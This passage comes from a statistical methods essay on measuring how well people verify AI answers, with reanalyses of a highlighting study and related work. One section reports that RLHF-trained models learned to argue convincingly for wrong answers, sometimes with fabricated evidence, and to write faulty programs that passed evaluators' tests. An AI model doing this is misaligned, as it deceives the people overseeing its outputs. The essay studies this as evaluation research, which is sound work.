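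Balanced studies have the same limitation. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with AI answers, four correct and four incorrect, and compared several ways of displaying the AI's uncertainty. Marking uncertainty word by word made people agree with the AI more often than showing no uncertainty did. Only testing a second mix of correct and incorrect answers could show whether it would still do so if seven of the eight were correct.

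### Testing the assumption

A direct test needs two groups to judge the same answers, mixed in with other answers that are wrong at different rates. Suppose every participant judges 20 answers, and four of these, two correct and two incorrect, are the same for everyone. For one group, the other 16 are all correct, so 90% of the 20 are correct. For the other group, eight of the 16 are incorrect, so 50% of the 20 are correct. The researchers place the four shared answers among the later ones, when people have had a chance to form an impression of the model, and compare the two groups on those four alone. Any difference then comes from the surrounding answers. Telling half of each group the true percentage of correct answers would separate the effect of knowing it from the effect of experiencing it.

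Such a test matters most when a method appears to do better by making people more willing to accept answers, as highlights do in *HoT* at m = 0.9. People shown plain answers might also accept more of them once they found that nine in ten were right.

Signal detection theory gives an idea of how much this could matter. The pooled accuracies imply a sensitivity (d′) of 1.39 for plain answers and 1.14 for highlighted ones. If people with plain answers relaxed their threshold until they accepted 45% of wrong answers, as the highlight group did, they would accept about 90% of correct ones. Their overall accuracy at m = 0.9 would be 86.3%, compared with 81.5% for highlights. People with highlights might relax too, but because their sensitivity is lower, they would still accept fewer correct answers at any given rate of accepting wrong ones. This is only an illustration, since it treats averages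 over many people and answers as if they came from one judge. Still, the estimated advantage of highlights depends on people with plain answers staying as cautious when 90% of answers are correct as they were when 50% were.

### What a timeout counts as

A study's procedure can move H_c and H_i in the same way as a change in threshold. *HoT*'s rule of scoring timeouts as rejections does so, and probably affected the slower plain group more. To see by how much, let t be the share of judgments that run out of time, and assume it is the same for correct and incorrect answers. If h_c and h_i are the accuracies among judgments that people did finish, the measured accuracies are

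H_c = (1 − t) × h_c

H_i = (1 − t) × h_i + t

Through the scoring rule, a small number of timeouts could account for the whole advantage of highlights on correct answers. If people with plain answers ran out of time on 6.7% of judgments and people with highlights never did, h_c would be 84.5% for both groups. The disadvantage on incorrect answers is much harder to explain this way, because it would take timeouts on 38% of plain judgments. *HoT*'s finding that highlights lead people to accept more wrong answers is therefore better supported than its finding that highlights help people recognise right ones. The estimated gain at m = 0.9 depends on the weaker finding.

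The rule makes sense where unverified answers go unused, as with an editor who will not print an unchecked claim. But an office worker with a deadline may well use the answer anyway, and a timeout should then count as an acceptance. If the same 6.7% of timeouts were counted as acceptances, people with plain answers would have an H_c of 85.5% and an H_i of 65.5%. Their overall accuracy at m = 0.9 would be 83.5%, which is two points above that of people with highlights instead of 3.4 points below.

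Excluding timeouts can also bias the estimates, since the answers that take longest to check are probably the hardest to judge. It is better to record timeouts as a third outcome and report their number separately for correct and incorrect answers in each group. Readers can then count timeouts according to what people would do with an unfinished check in the target setting.

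## Measuring uncertainty and planning the sample

Even with suitable participants, answers and conditions, researchers observe only some people judging some answers, so a second sample would give different values of H_c, H_i and therefore P. How much these values vary between samples depends on the number of judgments, people and answers, and on how the researchers divide the judgments between correct and incorrect answers.

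### The variance of the estimate

Let e_c and e_i be the amounts by which a study's estimates of H_c and H_i miss the true values. If m is known exactly, the error in P is m × e_c + (1 − m) × e_i. The variance is the average of the square of this error over many repetitions of the study. Multiplying out the square gives

Var(P) = m² × Var(H_c) + (1 − m)² × Var(H_i) + 2m(1 − m) × Cov(H_c, H_i)

The covariance in the last term is positive if studies that overestimate one accuracy tend to overestimate the other too, and negative if they tend to underestimate the other. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the estimate.

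If all the judgments are independent, the covariance is zero and the other two variances are

Var(H_c) = H_c × (1 − H_c) / n_c

Var(H_i) = H_i × (1 − H_i) / n_i

In the running example, m = 0.9, H_c = 0.85 and H_i = 0.60. With 100 judgments of correct answers and 100 of incorrect answers, the standard error is 3.6 points for H_c and 4.9 for H_i. The variance of P is 0.81 × 0.001275 + 0.01 × 0.0024 = 0.00106, so the standard error of P is 3.3 points and the 95% interval around the estimate of 82.5% is about 76% to 89%. Almost 98% of that variance comes from H_c, because squaring the weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives the variance of H_c 81 times the weight of the variance of H_i.

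When m is itself an estimate from a separate sample, its error passes into P through the slope of the line, H_c − H_i, and adds a fourth term:

(H_c − H_i)² × Var(m)

This slope is easy to confuse with Youden's J, H_c + H_i − 1, which is the slope of the acceptance rate. Checking 200 random answers gives m a standard error of 2.1 points at m = 0.9. With a slope of 0.25, this raises the standard error of P only from 3.25 to 3.29 points. The term for m is zero if m is the model's score on every question in the target dataset. If m is instead estimated from the acceptance rate, it depends on the same H_c and H_i, so the errors are not independent and the simple sum is wrong.

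When comparing two displays at the same m, the multiplier is (g + l)², with g and l as in the break-even formula. An error in m changes the estimates for both displays, so only the difference between the slopes of their lines matters.

### Why one person's two accuracies may be negatively related

Most studies ask each participant to judge both correct and incorrect answers, so the covariance is rarely zero. Suppose half of potential participants are trusting and half are cautious. Trusting people accept 95% of correct answers and catch 40% of incorrect ones, while cautious people accept 75% and catch 80%. The averages are again 0.85 and 0.60. A study that by chance recruits too many trusting people will overestimate H_c and underestimate H_i, and the two errors partly cancel in P.

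At m = 0.9, trusting people have an overall accuracy of 89.5% and cautious people 75.5%, so the standard deviation across people is 7.0 points. Ignoring the covariance would give 9.2. People also differ in skill and effort, which raises the covariance. If half the participants were better at both tasks (95% and 80%) and half were worse at both (75% and 40%), the standard deviation would be 11.0 points. Real groups contain both kinds of variation, so the sign of the covariance has to be estimated from data.

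The simplest way to include it is to calculate m × H_c + (1 − m) × H_i for each participant, then divide the standard deviation of those scores by the square root of the number of participants. This works when everyone has judged at least a few answers of each kind.

### Repeated judgments by one person or of one answer

Ten judgments by one person carry less information than one judgment by each of ten people, because a careless or suspicious person affects all ten of their own judgments. The usual correction multiplies the variance by 1 + (k − 1) × ρ, where k is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With five judgments each and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 1.8 times as large, so 100 judgments carry as much information as about 56 independent ones.

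Different people's judgments of the same answer are related too. *Human Study Analysis*, a page on the highlighting project's website, lists the answers that participants misjudged most often. Five of the eight people who saw the fog problem, which had 4,100 in place of 4,097, got it wrong. Six of seven misjudged an answer about the largest racial groups in a census. The official answer counts Hispanic residents as a racial group, although the passage describes them as "of any race". If the official answer is unfair, everyone who accepted the answer they were shown was unfairly marked wrong.

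The 20 answers at the top of the list received 118 of the 595 judgments but account for 67 of the 151 wrong ones. Of these 20 answers, 19 are incorrect. Some of this concentration is due to chance, because the list ranks answers by observed error rate. Still, it would be unwise to treat eight judgments of the fog problem as eight separate pieces of evidence about arithmetic errors in general.

Bootstrapping can estimate the combined uncertainty from sampling both people and answers. It draws a new list of participants at random from the original list, with replacement, so some people appear more than once and others not at all. Each person's judgments of correct and incorrect answers stay together, which preserves the covariance. Bootstrapping also draws new lists of correct and incorrect answers, each from its own original list, and then recalculates H_c, H_i and P. After several thousand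 repetitions, the standard deviation of the values of P gives its standard error.

Resampling people and answers together overstates the uncertainty when each person judges only a few answers, because it counts the randomness of single judgments more than once. Suppose 20 people each judge five of 20 correct answers, and five people judge each answer. Average accuracy is 85%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points between people and 15 between answers.

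| What the computer redraws | Standard error of H_c |
|---|---|
| Single judgments | 3.6 points |
| People | 4.1 points |
| Answers | 4.7 points |
| People and answers together | about 7 points |

The true standard error is 5.1 points. We can recover it by running the first three versions separately and combining their variances:

Var = Var(people redrawn) + Var(answers redrawn) − Var(judgments redrawn)

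Here the combined variance is 4.1² + 4.7² − 3.6², or about 5.1². The third term is subtracted because the first two both include the randomness of single judgments. The same formula works for P. When two displays use the same answers, each redrawn list of answers should apply to both, so that an answer's general difficulty cancels out of the comparison.

Recruiting more people can't make up for having few answers. With 200 people instead of 20 judging the same 20 answers, the standard error falls only from 5.1 to 3.6 points, because the choice of answers alone contributes 3.4. Treating the 1,000 judgments as independent would give a standard error of 1.1 points.

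### How uncertain the highlighting result is

*HoT* prints a ± figure beside each accuracy but does not explain what it measures:

| | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 84.48 ± 20.28 | 54.83 ± 30.13 |
| Plain | 78.82 ± 28.26 | 72.21 ± 21.99 |

These are probably standard deviations across participants. Another table in the paper, on the length of the models' responses, labels its ± figures as standard deviations. If the figures here were standard errors for groups of about 31 people, the standard deviation behind the first one would be 114 points, but accuracies between 0 and 100% cannot have a standard deviation much above 50. The same limit rules out 95% margins of error. Standard deviations across single judgments would be at least 36 points, which is larger than the reported figures.

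If each person judged five answers of each kind, chance alone would give standard deviations across people of about 16, 22, 18 and 20 points (reading the table row by row). The published standard deviations are all somewhat larger, as expected if people also differ in skill and caution. They might instead describe variation across answers, but with about 2.5 judgments per version of each answer, chance alone would produce larger standard deviations than three of the four published.

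Assume, then, that they are standard deviations across people, and that the 63 participants split almost evenly. Dividing by the square root of 31.5 gives standard errors of 3.6 and 5.4 points for highlighted answers and 5.0 and 3.9 for plain ones. The groups contain different people, so their variances add. At m = 0.9, leaving out the covariance,

Var(gain) = 0.81 × (3.6² + 5.0²) + 0.01 × (5.4² + 3.9²)

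The standard error, calculated from unrounded figures, is 5.6 points, so the estimated gain of 3.4 points has a 95% interval from about −8 to +14 points. With this mix of correct and incorrect answers, highlights could plausibly lower overall accuracy by several points or raise it by much more than 3.4.

The unknown covariance has little effect on the standard error, which would lie between 5.0 and 6.2 points even if each person's two accuracies were perfectly correlated, positively or negatively.

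The group sizes are also uncertain. The project page for *HoT* repeats the accuracies and ± figures without counts. *Human Study Analysis* reports a total of 595 judgments, 35 fewer than 63 people making ten each. The missing 35 may be the ones the researchers discarded for taking under five seconds. It does not divide the total by display or by whether the answer was correct, but it reports an average time of 55.9 seconds. Judgments averaged 47.26 seconds for highlighted answers and 62.38 seconds for the others, so about 43% were probably of highlighted answers, which suggests groups of roughly 27 and 36 people. The standard error is then 5.5 points instead of 5.6.

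*Human Study Analysis* reports that 74.6% of all judgments were right, but the plain average of the four published accuracies is 72.6%. The difference could arise if the published accuracies weight each person equally, if participants judged more correct answers than incorrect ones, or if the two sources handle timeouts differently. Identifying the cause would require the individual judgments, which would also make proper resampling possible.

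The calculation also leaves out most of the uncertainty from the choice of answers. Both groups judged the same 120 answers, so differences in general difficulty largely cancel, but differences in how much highlights help on each answer remain. If the ± figures instead describe variation across answers, the standard error would be about 4.1 points, and the interval would still include zero.

The direction of the effect is more certain for incorrect answers than for correct ones. Highlights lowered accuracy on incorrect answers by 17.4 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 30, so chance is an unlikely explanation. They raised accuracy on correct answers by 5.7 points, with an interval from about −6 to +18. If the true effect on correct answers is zero or negative, plain text is at least as good at every mix of correct and incorrect answers. If it is 18 points and the loss on incorrect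 answers is unchanged, the break-even share of correct answers is 49% instead of 75%.

Averaging over many benchmarks barely reduces the standard error, because the 85 published estimates all use the same four accuracies. Their average has a standard error of about 5.5 points, almost as large as that of the single estimate at m = 0.9. An 80% chance of detecting a true gain of 3.4 points would require a standard error of about 1.2 points. With the same design, that would take roughly 22 times as many participants, or 1,400 people, and many more than 120 answers.

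### Dividing a fixed number of judgments

Suppose a researcher can afford 200 judgments and wants the most precise estimate of P. Write a for the square root of H_c × (1 − H_c) and b for the square root of H_i × (1 − H_i). These are the standard deviations of a single judgment of each kind. With independent judgments,

Var(P) = m² × a² / n_c + (1 − m)² × b² / n_i

One more judgment of a correct answer reduces the variance by about m² × a² / n_c², and one more of an incorrect answer reduces it by about (1 − m)² × b² / n_i². If these differ, moving a judgment from the less useful kind to the more useful one improves the estimate. The best split makes them equal, which gives

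n_c / n_i = (m × a) / ((1 − m) × b)

In the running example, a is 0.357 and b is 0.490, so the ratio is 0.321 to 0.049, or about 174 judgments of correct answers to 26 of incorrect ones. Choi and colleagues derive the same rule for the labels used to measure an AI judge's accuracies. They point out that it depends on quantities nobody knows before the study. A small pilot can supply rough values, and rough values are enough, because precision changes slowly near the best split:

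| Judgments of correct and incorrect answers | Standard error of P | Standard error of H_c | Standard error of H_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 3.3 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| 150 and 50 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 6.9 |
| 174 and 26 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 9.6 |
| 180 and 20 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 11.0 |

The last row has the same mix of correct and incorrect answers as the target dataset, so a simple random sample is nearly as good as the best split for estimating P alone. A balanced study of 200 judgments estimates P only as precisely as a random sample of about 137.

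The equal split is much better for H_i. With 26 judgments, the 95% interval for H_i runs from about 41% to 79%, which is too wide to show whether people catch most errors. Comparing two displays is even harder. If each display had 26 judgments of incorrect answers, the standard error of the difference in H_i would be 13.6 points, and even a 17-point loss like the one in the highlighting study could easily be due to chance. With 100 judgments each, the standard error would be 6.9 points.

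A study that compares displays should therefore stay close to an equal split, because a change in how many errors people catch is usually one of its main results. For estimating P on a single display, a split of 150 and 50 is a good compromise. Compared with the best split for P, it raises the standard error of P by only 0.1 points and lowers that of H_i by 2.7 points.

Incorrect answers also take more labelling to find. At m = 0.9, labelling 200 random answers yields about 20 incorrect ones. Suppose people's accuracy varies across incorrect answers with a standard deviation of 20 points. Fifty judgments spread over those 20 answers then give H_i a standard error of 7.7 points, and 100 judgments lower it to 6.3. Labelling another 200 answers and spreading the 100 judgments over 40 incorrect ones lowers it to 5.5. The additional labels also make the estimate of m more precise.

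### Sampling by whether two models are right

Researchers comparing two models can use a more elaborate design. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied how human verification changes after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for answers that people tend to rate highly. They compared each model before and after this training, on questions about long passages and on programming problems. Thirty-five evaluators hired online had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program.

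For each task, the researchers drew 100 questions that both models answered correctly and 100 that both answered incorrectly. This let them compare judgments of the two models on the same questions with correctness held constant. They then added 50 questions that only one model answered correctly. Because this mix was artificial, they reweighted the judgments before calculating how often the models were correct, how often people approved their answers, and how often people misjudged them.

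The weight for each group of questions is its share of the whole dataset divided by its share of the sample. With invented shares for the dataset, the calculation looks like this:

| Questions on which | Share of dataset | Questions sampled | Share of sample | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both models are right | 40% | 100 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Both models are wrong | 30% | 100 | 40% | 0.75 |
| Only one model is right | 30% | 50 | 20% | 1.50 |

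If people misjudged 30%, 60% and 45% of one model's answers in these three groups, the unweighted error rate would be 45% and the weighted rate 43.5%. Reweighting H_c and H_i by m is the same method with two groups instead of three.

RLHF made the models more convincing but hardly more accurate. Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model in two ways, once with a reward based on human judgments of similar answers and once with a general reward based on people's preferences between chatbot responses.

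| | Share of all answers misjudged, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the question-answering models' outputs contained more consistent arguments for wrong answers and more convincing evidence, some of it fabricated. Many of the wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

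To check whether a few gullible evaluators had produced the result, the researchers compared each evaluator's error rate on the two models. It rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of evaluators in the three settings, and paired tests gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049. Pairing removes stable differences between people, but the highlighting study could not use it because each participant saw only one display. With only ten programmers, a 14-point rise in the error rate was barely significant. The tests also treat people as the only source of chance variation, ignoring the choice of questions.

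H_i in the formula for P has to cover all of a model's wrong answers, so it can't be calculated by subtracting the last column of the table from 100%. For the general reward after RLHF, that would give 29.8%. Wen and colleagues calculated this column only from questions that both models got wrong. The restriction makes the comparison between models fair, since neither one's errors come from easier questions, but it leaves out each model's wrong answers to questions that the other model got right.

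Suppose the trained model is the wrong one on half of the questions where the models differ. In the invented dataset, its wrong answers then make up 45% of the total, 30 points from questions that both models got wrong and 15 from questions that only it did. If people catch 30% of the first kind and 50% of the second,

H_i = (30 × 0.30 + 15 × 0.50) / 45 = 36.7%

Using 30% instead would make P three points too low. The error could also go the other way, because mistakes on questions that another model can answer are not necessarily easier to catch. The researchers also counted an evaluator who was exactly 50% confident as disagreeing with the model, which raises H_i and lowers H_c, just as counting timeouts as rejections does.

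The 50 questions on which the models differed were enough to estimate the overall error rate, but they would be too few to estimate H_i precisely. In this example, about 25 of them would show the trained model's wrong answers, compared with 100 from the questions that both models got wrong. With one judgment per question, H_i would have a standard error of 4.5 points, and more than half of its variance would come from those 25 judgments. Replacing about 20 of the questions that both models got right with questions on which they differ would make H_i more precise and H_c somewhat less precise.

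## What the overall figure hides and what to report with it

Overall verification accuracy (P) counts accepting a correct answer and catching an error equally. When most answers are correct, P depends mainly on how readily people accept correct answers, and people can raise it by checking less. A study that reports P should therefore report other figures too, starting with the accuracy people would reach without checking at all.

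### Checking compared with accepting everything

Accepting every answer unread gives an overall accuracy of m. Checking does better when

m × H_c + (1 − m) × H_i > m

Subtracting m × H_c from both sides gives

(1 − m) × H_i > m × (1 − H_c)

The left side is the errors people catch, as a share of all answers, and the right side is the good answers they reject. Checking raises overall accuracy only if people catch more errors than they reject good answers. Solving for m, this happens when

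m < H_i / (H_i + 1 − H_c)

In the running example (H_c = 0.85, H_i = 0.60), the threshold is 0.60 / 0.75, or 80%. In the highlighting study, it is 77.9% with highlights and 77.3% without. Once m, the share of AI answers that are correct, passes about 78%, accepting every answer is more accurate than checking with either display. At m = 0.9, accepting every answer is 90% accurate, compared with 81.5% for people checking with highlights and 78.2% for people checking plain text.

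In 76 of the 85 comparisons in *HoT*, the model's accuracy with highlighted reasoning was above 77.9%, the threshold above which accepting every answer beats the estimated accuracy of people checking with highlights. On AQUA, for example, Gemini 1.5 Flash was right 96.06% of the time, but the estimate for people checking its highlighted answers is 83.33%. The average gain of 3.33 points is therefore mostly a gain over another way of checking that also scores lower than accepting every answer.

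Highlights give higher overall accuracy than plain text only when m is above the break-even share of 75.4%. They are the most accurate of the three options only when m is between 75.4% and 77.9%, and the study was too small to show that this range exists.

In real experiments, people have also scored below the model they were checking. In the chat experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants were 71% accurate, while the model alone was 75% accurate.

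### Errors among accepted answers

Checking may still be worthwhile, because people do different things with accepted and rejected answers. They use the accepted ones, so it matters how many of those are wrong. Here is what happens to 1,000 answers at m = 0.9:

| | Accepting everything | Checking with highlights | Checking plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers accepted | 1,000 | 805 | 737 |
| Errors among them | 100 (10%) | 45 (5.6%) | 28 (3.8%) |
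| Errors caught | 0 | 55 | 72 |
| Correct answers rejected | 0 | 140 | 191 |

The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

(1 − m) × (1 − H_i) / [m × H_c + (1 − m) × (1 − H_i)]

Highlights cut it from 10% to 5.6%, and plain text cuts it to 3.8%. P ranks these three options in exactly the opposite order.

The same result is simpler in odds. Before anyone checks, the odds that an answer is correct are m / (1 − m), or 9 to 1. Once someone accepts the answer, they are

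[m / (1 − m)] × [H_c / (1 − H_i)]

The second factor, which medical researchers call the positive likelihood ratio, is 1.9 with highlights and 2.8 with plain text, whatever the value of m. It conveniently measures how much more a reader should trust an answer because somebody accepted it.

What happens to the rejected answers matters too. If a person redoes them, checking improves the final set of answers as long as the redone answers are right more often than the rejected ones were. About 72% of the rejected answers were correct with either display. If people got 90% of the redone answers right, 93.5% of the final set would be correct with highlights and 94.6% with plain text, compared with 90% if nobody checked. (The rejected answers may come from harder questions, so 90% could be optimistic.)

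At the study's average speeds, checking 1,000 answers would take about 13 hours with highlights and 17 hours without. People check faster with highlights but catch proportionally fewer errors, so each error caught takes 14.4 minutes either way. Half of the answers used to measure these speeds were wrong, and people may work faster when errors are rare.

### Ability to tell right from wrong, and willingness to accept

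H_c and H_i both depend on how well people can tell correct answers from incorrect ones and on how willing they are to accept an answer when unsure. Signal detection theory separates the two. Sensitivity (d′), introduced earlier, measures the ability. The criterion measures the willingness, as the position of the acceptance threshold relative to the midpoint between the average evidence for correct and incorrect answers:

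c = −½ × [z(H_c) − z(H_i)]

A criterion of zero means that people are equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers. A negative one means that they lean towards accepting.

| | z(H_c) | z(H_i) | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted | 1.01 | 0.12 | 1.14 | −0.45 |
| Plain | 0.80 | 0.59 | 1.39 | −0.11 |

People with highlights had lower sensitivity and a lower threshold for accepting answers. If both groups had set their threshold at the midpoint, people with plain text would have been 75.6% accurate on both correct and incorrect answers, and people with highlights 71.5%. The higher H_c with highlights therefore comes from the lower threshold.

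The meaning of c's sign varies between papers, so it is worth checking before comparing them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which applies the theory to whether language models act when they should, uses the same convention as here, so a positive c means caution about saying yes. Other papers treat an error as the signal and rejection as the "yes", so a negative c indicates suspicion.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, use the second convention. They had five language models review restaurant recommendations that were either correct or broke exactly one of the user's criteria. The reviewing models always had the customer review that exposed the error. The researchers varied how detailed an account of its checks the recommending model appeared to give, and whether labels showed which restaurant each customer review described. The reviewing models caught at least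 99% of the errors at every level of detail, but some rejected more correct recommendations as the accounts became more detailed. In the most affected model, the share of correct recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96%.

If that reviewer caught every error, its overall accuracy at m = 0.9 would fall from about 48% to 14%. A reader who saw only those figures might conclude that the detailed accounts had made errors harder for it to find. Missed errors would also need a different remedy from unnecessary suspicion. The labels on the customer reviews removed much of that suspicion, but not all of it. The two models from Anthropic barely changed, with or without labels.

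#### Limits of calculating d′ from averages

The highlighting study's d′ values come from accuracies averaged over people. Because d′ is not linear in accuracy, these values can differ from the average of each person's d′. In the earlier example, the trusting people (95% and 40%) have a d′ of 1.39 and the cautious people (75% and 80%) have a d′ of 1.52. Their average d′ is 1.45, but calculating d′ from their combined accuracies of 85% and 60% gives 1.29.

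Variation in caution therefore makes a group look worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones than its members are. The shortfall of 0.16 in this example is about two thirds of the difference between the two displays in the highlighting study. If people who saw highlights varied more in how much they trusted them, averaging could explain part of the apparent loss in sensitivity.

Calculating d′ for each person avoids this problem, but someone who accepts all five correct answers has an H_c of 1, for which z is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, recommends adding one half to the count of successes and one to the number of answers. Five out of five then becomes 5.5 / 6, or 92%. But with this correction, someone who judges every answer correctly gets a d′ of only 2.77 with five answers of each kind,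 compared with 4.67 with 50 of each. A better option for short studies is a regression model that gives each person their own threshold and estimates sensitivity from everyone's judgments together.

The theory also assumes that the evidence for correct answers and the evidence for incorrect answers follow bell curves of equal width. A single pair of accuracies per display isn't enough to test this, though confidence ratings could be. The theory doesn't cover timeouts either, which *HoT* scored as rejections whatever the person thought of the answer. The d′ values are useful for interpreting H_c and H_i, but for these reasons they should not replace them.

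#### The best threshold when errors are rare

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives the threshold with the highest expected value. In the terms used here, a person should reject an answer only if what they see is at least

[m / (1 − m)] × (cost of a wrong rejection / cost of a wrong acceptance)

times as likely for an incorrect answer as for a correct one. With equal costs and m = 0.9, that means nine times as likely. People with a d′ of 1.39 who followed this rule would accept 99% of correct answers and catch only 19% of incorrect ones. Their overall accuracy would be 90.8%, hardly better than accepting everything. With a d′ of 1.14, it would be 90.3%.

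At this sensitivity, people could be at most slightly more accurate overall than the model, and only by accepting four in five of its wrong answers. An organisation that would be unhappy with that does not regard the two kinds of mistake as equally bad, so P is the wrong figure for it to maximise.

### When the two mistakes have different costs

Rejecting a correct answer may waste a few minutes on repeated work, while accepting an incorrect one could put a false figure in a contract. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* points out that deciding which mistake matters more in medical testing is a clinical question, not a statistical one. Likewise, the people who use the AI's answers have to decide how serious each kind of mistake is.

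Only the ratio matters. Let k be how much worse it is to accept an incorrect answer than to reject it, divided by how much worse it is to reject a correct answer than to accept it. Counting the cost of a wrong rejection as 1, the average cost per answer is

m × (1 − H_c) + k × (1 − m) × (1 − H_i)

This is the expected cost that Godau and colleagues recommend for medical image classifiers, calculated using the target's share of correct answers instead of the study's. When k = 1, it equals 1 − P.

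Accepting everything costs k × (1 − m). Checking is cheaper if

m × (1 − H_c) < k × (1 − m) × H_i

or k > m × (1 − H_c) / [(1 − m) × H_i]. With highlights at m = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 0.1552 / (0.1 × 0.5483), or about 2.5. For plain text it is 2.6.

To compare the two displays, recall that highlights gain g = 5.66 points on correct answers and lose l = 17.38 points on incorrect ones. They cost less than plain text if the gain outweighs the loss:

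m × g > k × (1 − m) × l

or k < (m × g) / [(1 − m) × l]. At m = 0.9, this is 0.9 × 5.66 / (0.1 × 17.38), or about 2.9. Highlights are therefore the best option only if a wrong acceptance is between 2.5 and 2.9 times as costly as a wrong rejection.

There is also an upper limit. If wrong acceptances are costly enough, it is better to reject everything and do without the model. That happens when k exceeds m × H_c / [(1 − m) × (1 − H_i)], which is 25.5 for plain text. At m = 0.9, the lowest-cost choices are:

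| A wrong acceptance costs | Lowest-cost option |
|---|---|
| Less than 2.5 times a wrong rejection | Accept everything |
| 2.5 to 2.9 times | Check with highlights |
| 2.9 to 25.5 times | Check plain text |
| More than 25.5 times | Reject everything |

All the boundaries are proportional to m / (1 − m). At m = 0.95 they roughly double, and highlights are the best option between 5.4 and 6.2. Given the sampling error in the four accuracies, the range where highlights are best could easily be much wider or disappear.

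These boundaries don't include the time spent checking. If a wrong rejection wastes five minutes, adding the study's average checking times moves the range for highlights from 2.5–2.9 to 5.4–5.8. Checking is faster with highlights, but the range stays narrow because accepting everything takes no checking time.

Medical researchers make the same comparison with a measure called net benefit. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, which evaluates screening for opioid misuse, subtracts false positives, weighted by their relative harm, from true positives. A classifier adds clinical value only if its net benefit is higher than that of both treating every patient and treating none. In verification, the corresponding defaults are accepting every answer and rejecting every answer, and the net benefit of checking is m × H_c − k × (1 − m) ×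 (1 − H_i).

People may find it hard to name k directly. An easier question is how sure they would need to be that an answer is correct before using it unchecked. If they say 75%, they would accept one wrong answer for every three right ones, so k is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar exercise for ovarian tumours. Surgeons who would perform advanced surgery at a 10% risk of cancer accept up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one. Clinicians from different countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, which correspond to ratios from 19 down to 1.5.

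With this much disagreement, using a single value of k would settle little. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, suggest plotting benefit against preference and looking for the option with the highest benefit across a range of preferences. On the highlighting study's figures at m = 0.9, plain text has the highest benefit for any k from 2.9 to 25.5. Highlights are not best over any range nearly as wide.

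### Other summary measures

Researchers often want one number that does not depend on m. Several are in use, and they treat accepting everything very differently:

| | Highlighted | Plain | Accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy at m = 0.9 | 81.5% | 78.2% | 90.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 69.7% | 75.5% | 50.0% |
| Youden's J | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Harmonic mean of H_c and H_i | 66.5% | 75.4% | 0% |

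Balanced accuracy is how often people would be right if half the answers were correct. J is twice balanced accuracy minus one, so the two rank methods in the same order. *Balanced Accuracy* also explains how J affects comparisons between models. If one model is right ten percentage points more often than another, and H_c and H_i are the same for both, people's acceptance rates for the two will differ by ten points times J, which is 5.1 points for plain text and 3.9 for highlights. A low J makes real differences between models harder to see in acceptance rates.

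The harmonic mean, 2 × H_c × H_i / (H_c + H_i), drops below balanced accuracy as the two accuracies move apart. Accuracies of 90% and 50% have a harmonic mean of 64%, while two accuracies of 70% have a harmonic mean of 70%. Balanced accuracy is 70% in both cases. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the harmonic mean to compare AI models that look for mistakes in mathematical solutions, so that the score penalises models for being overly critical as well as for missing errors. A model gets credit for an incorrect solution only if it finds the earliest wrong step, which is stricter than rejecting the solution.

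A measure like this is useful when test sets have different mixes of correct and incorrect answers. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, but experts found faulty steps in many solutions whose final answer was right. On the hardest of the four sets, 241 of 1,000 solutions were correct throughout, compared with 193 of 400 on the easiest, so pooled averages from the two sets would not be comparable.

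The drawback of the harmonic mean is that the relative weight it gives the two kinds of mistake changes with the accuracies. When the accuracies are 90% and 50%, a small improvement in the lower one raises the score 3.2 times as much as an equal improvement in the higher one. When both are 70%, the two improvements raise it equally. The harmonic mean is therefore better for showing that a method is much more accurate on one kind of answer than the other than for choosing which method to use.

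Zheng and colleagues call their measure the F1 score, but the usual F1 score is the harmonic mean of two other quantities, the share of correct answers that people accept and the share of accepted answers that are correct, and it depends on m. At m = 0.9, a person who accepts every answer scores 94.7% on the usual definition and zero on Zheng and colleagues' definition. Of the 32 measures that Van Calster and colleagues reviewed, the usual F1 score was the only one that failed both of their main criteria. A model can score higher on it by giving wrong probabilities, and it does not properly account for the consequences of mistakes.

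Zhu and colleagues' error verifiability measure, v_bal, is designed to show whether the model's justification helps. Raters may do well only because the answers are easy, so v_bal further splits balanced accuracy by whether a rater judges the answer correctly without the justification. Suppose people judge 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect answers correctly from the answer alone. With the justification, they judge 95% of those answers correctly but only 40% of the rest. Balanced accuracy is 84%, but v_bal is 67.5%, because it gives the harder answers half the weight instead of a fifth.

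That makes v_bal a good measure for developers who want clearer explanations, but it does not describe how often people will be right on any natural set of answers. It also can't be calculated from the highlighting study, because nobody in that study judged the answers without the reasoning. In Zhu and colleagues' own experiment with 19 students, accuracy was 83.6% with the answer alone and 80.9% with the justification added. If the students had seen only answers with justifications, researchers might have credited the justifications for accuracy that came from the students' own ability.

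#### For and against measures that ignore the mix

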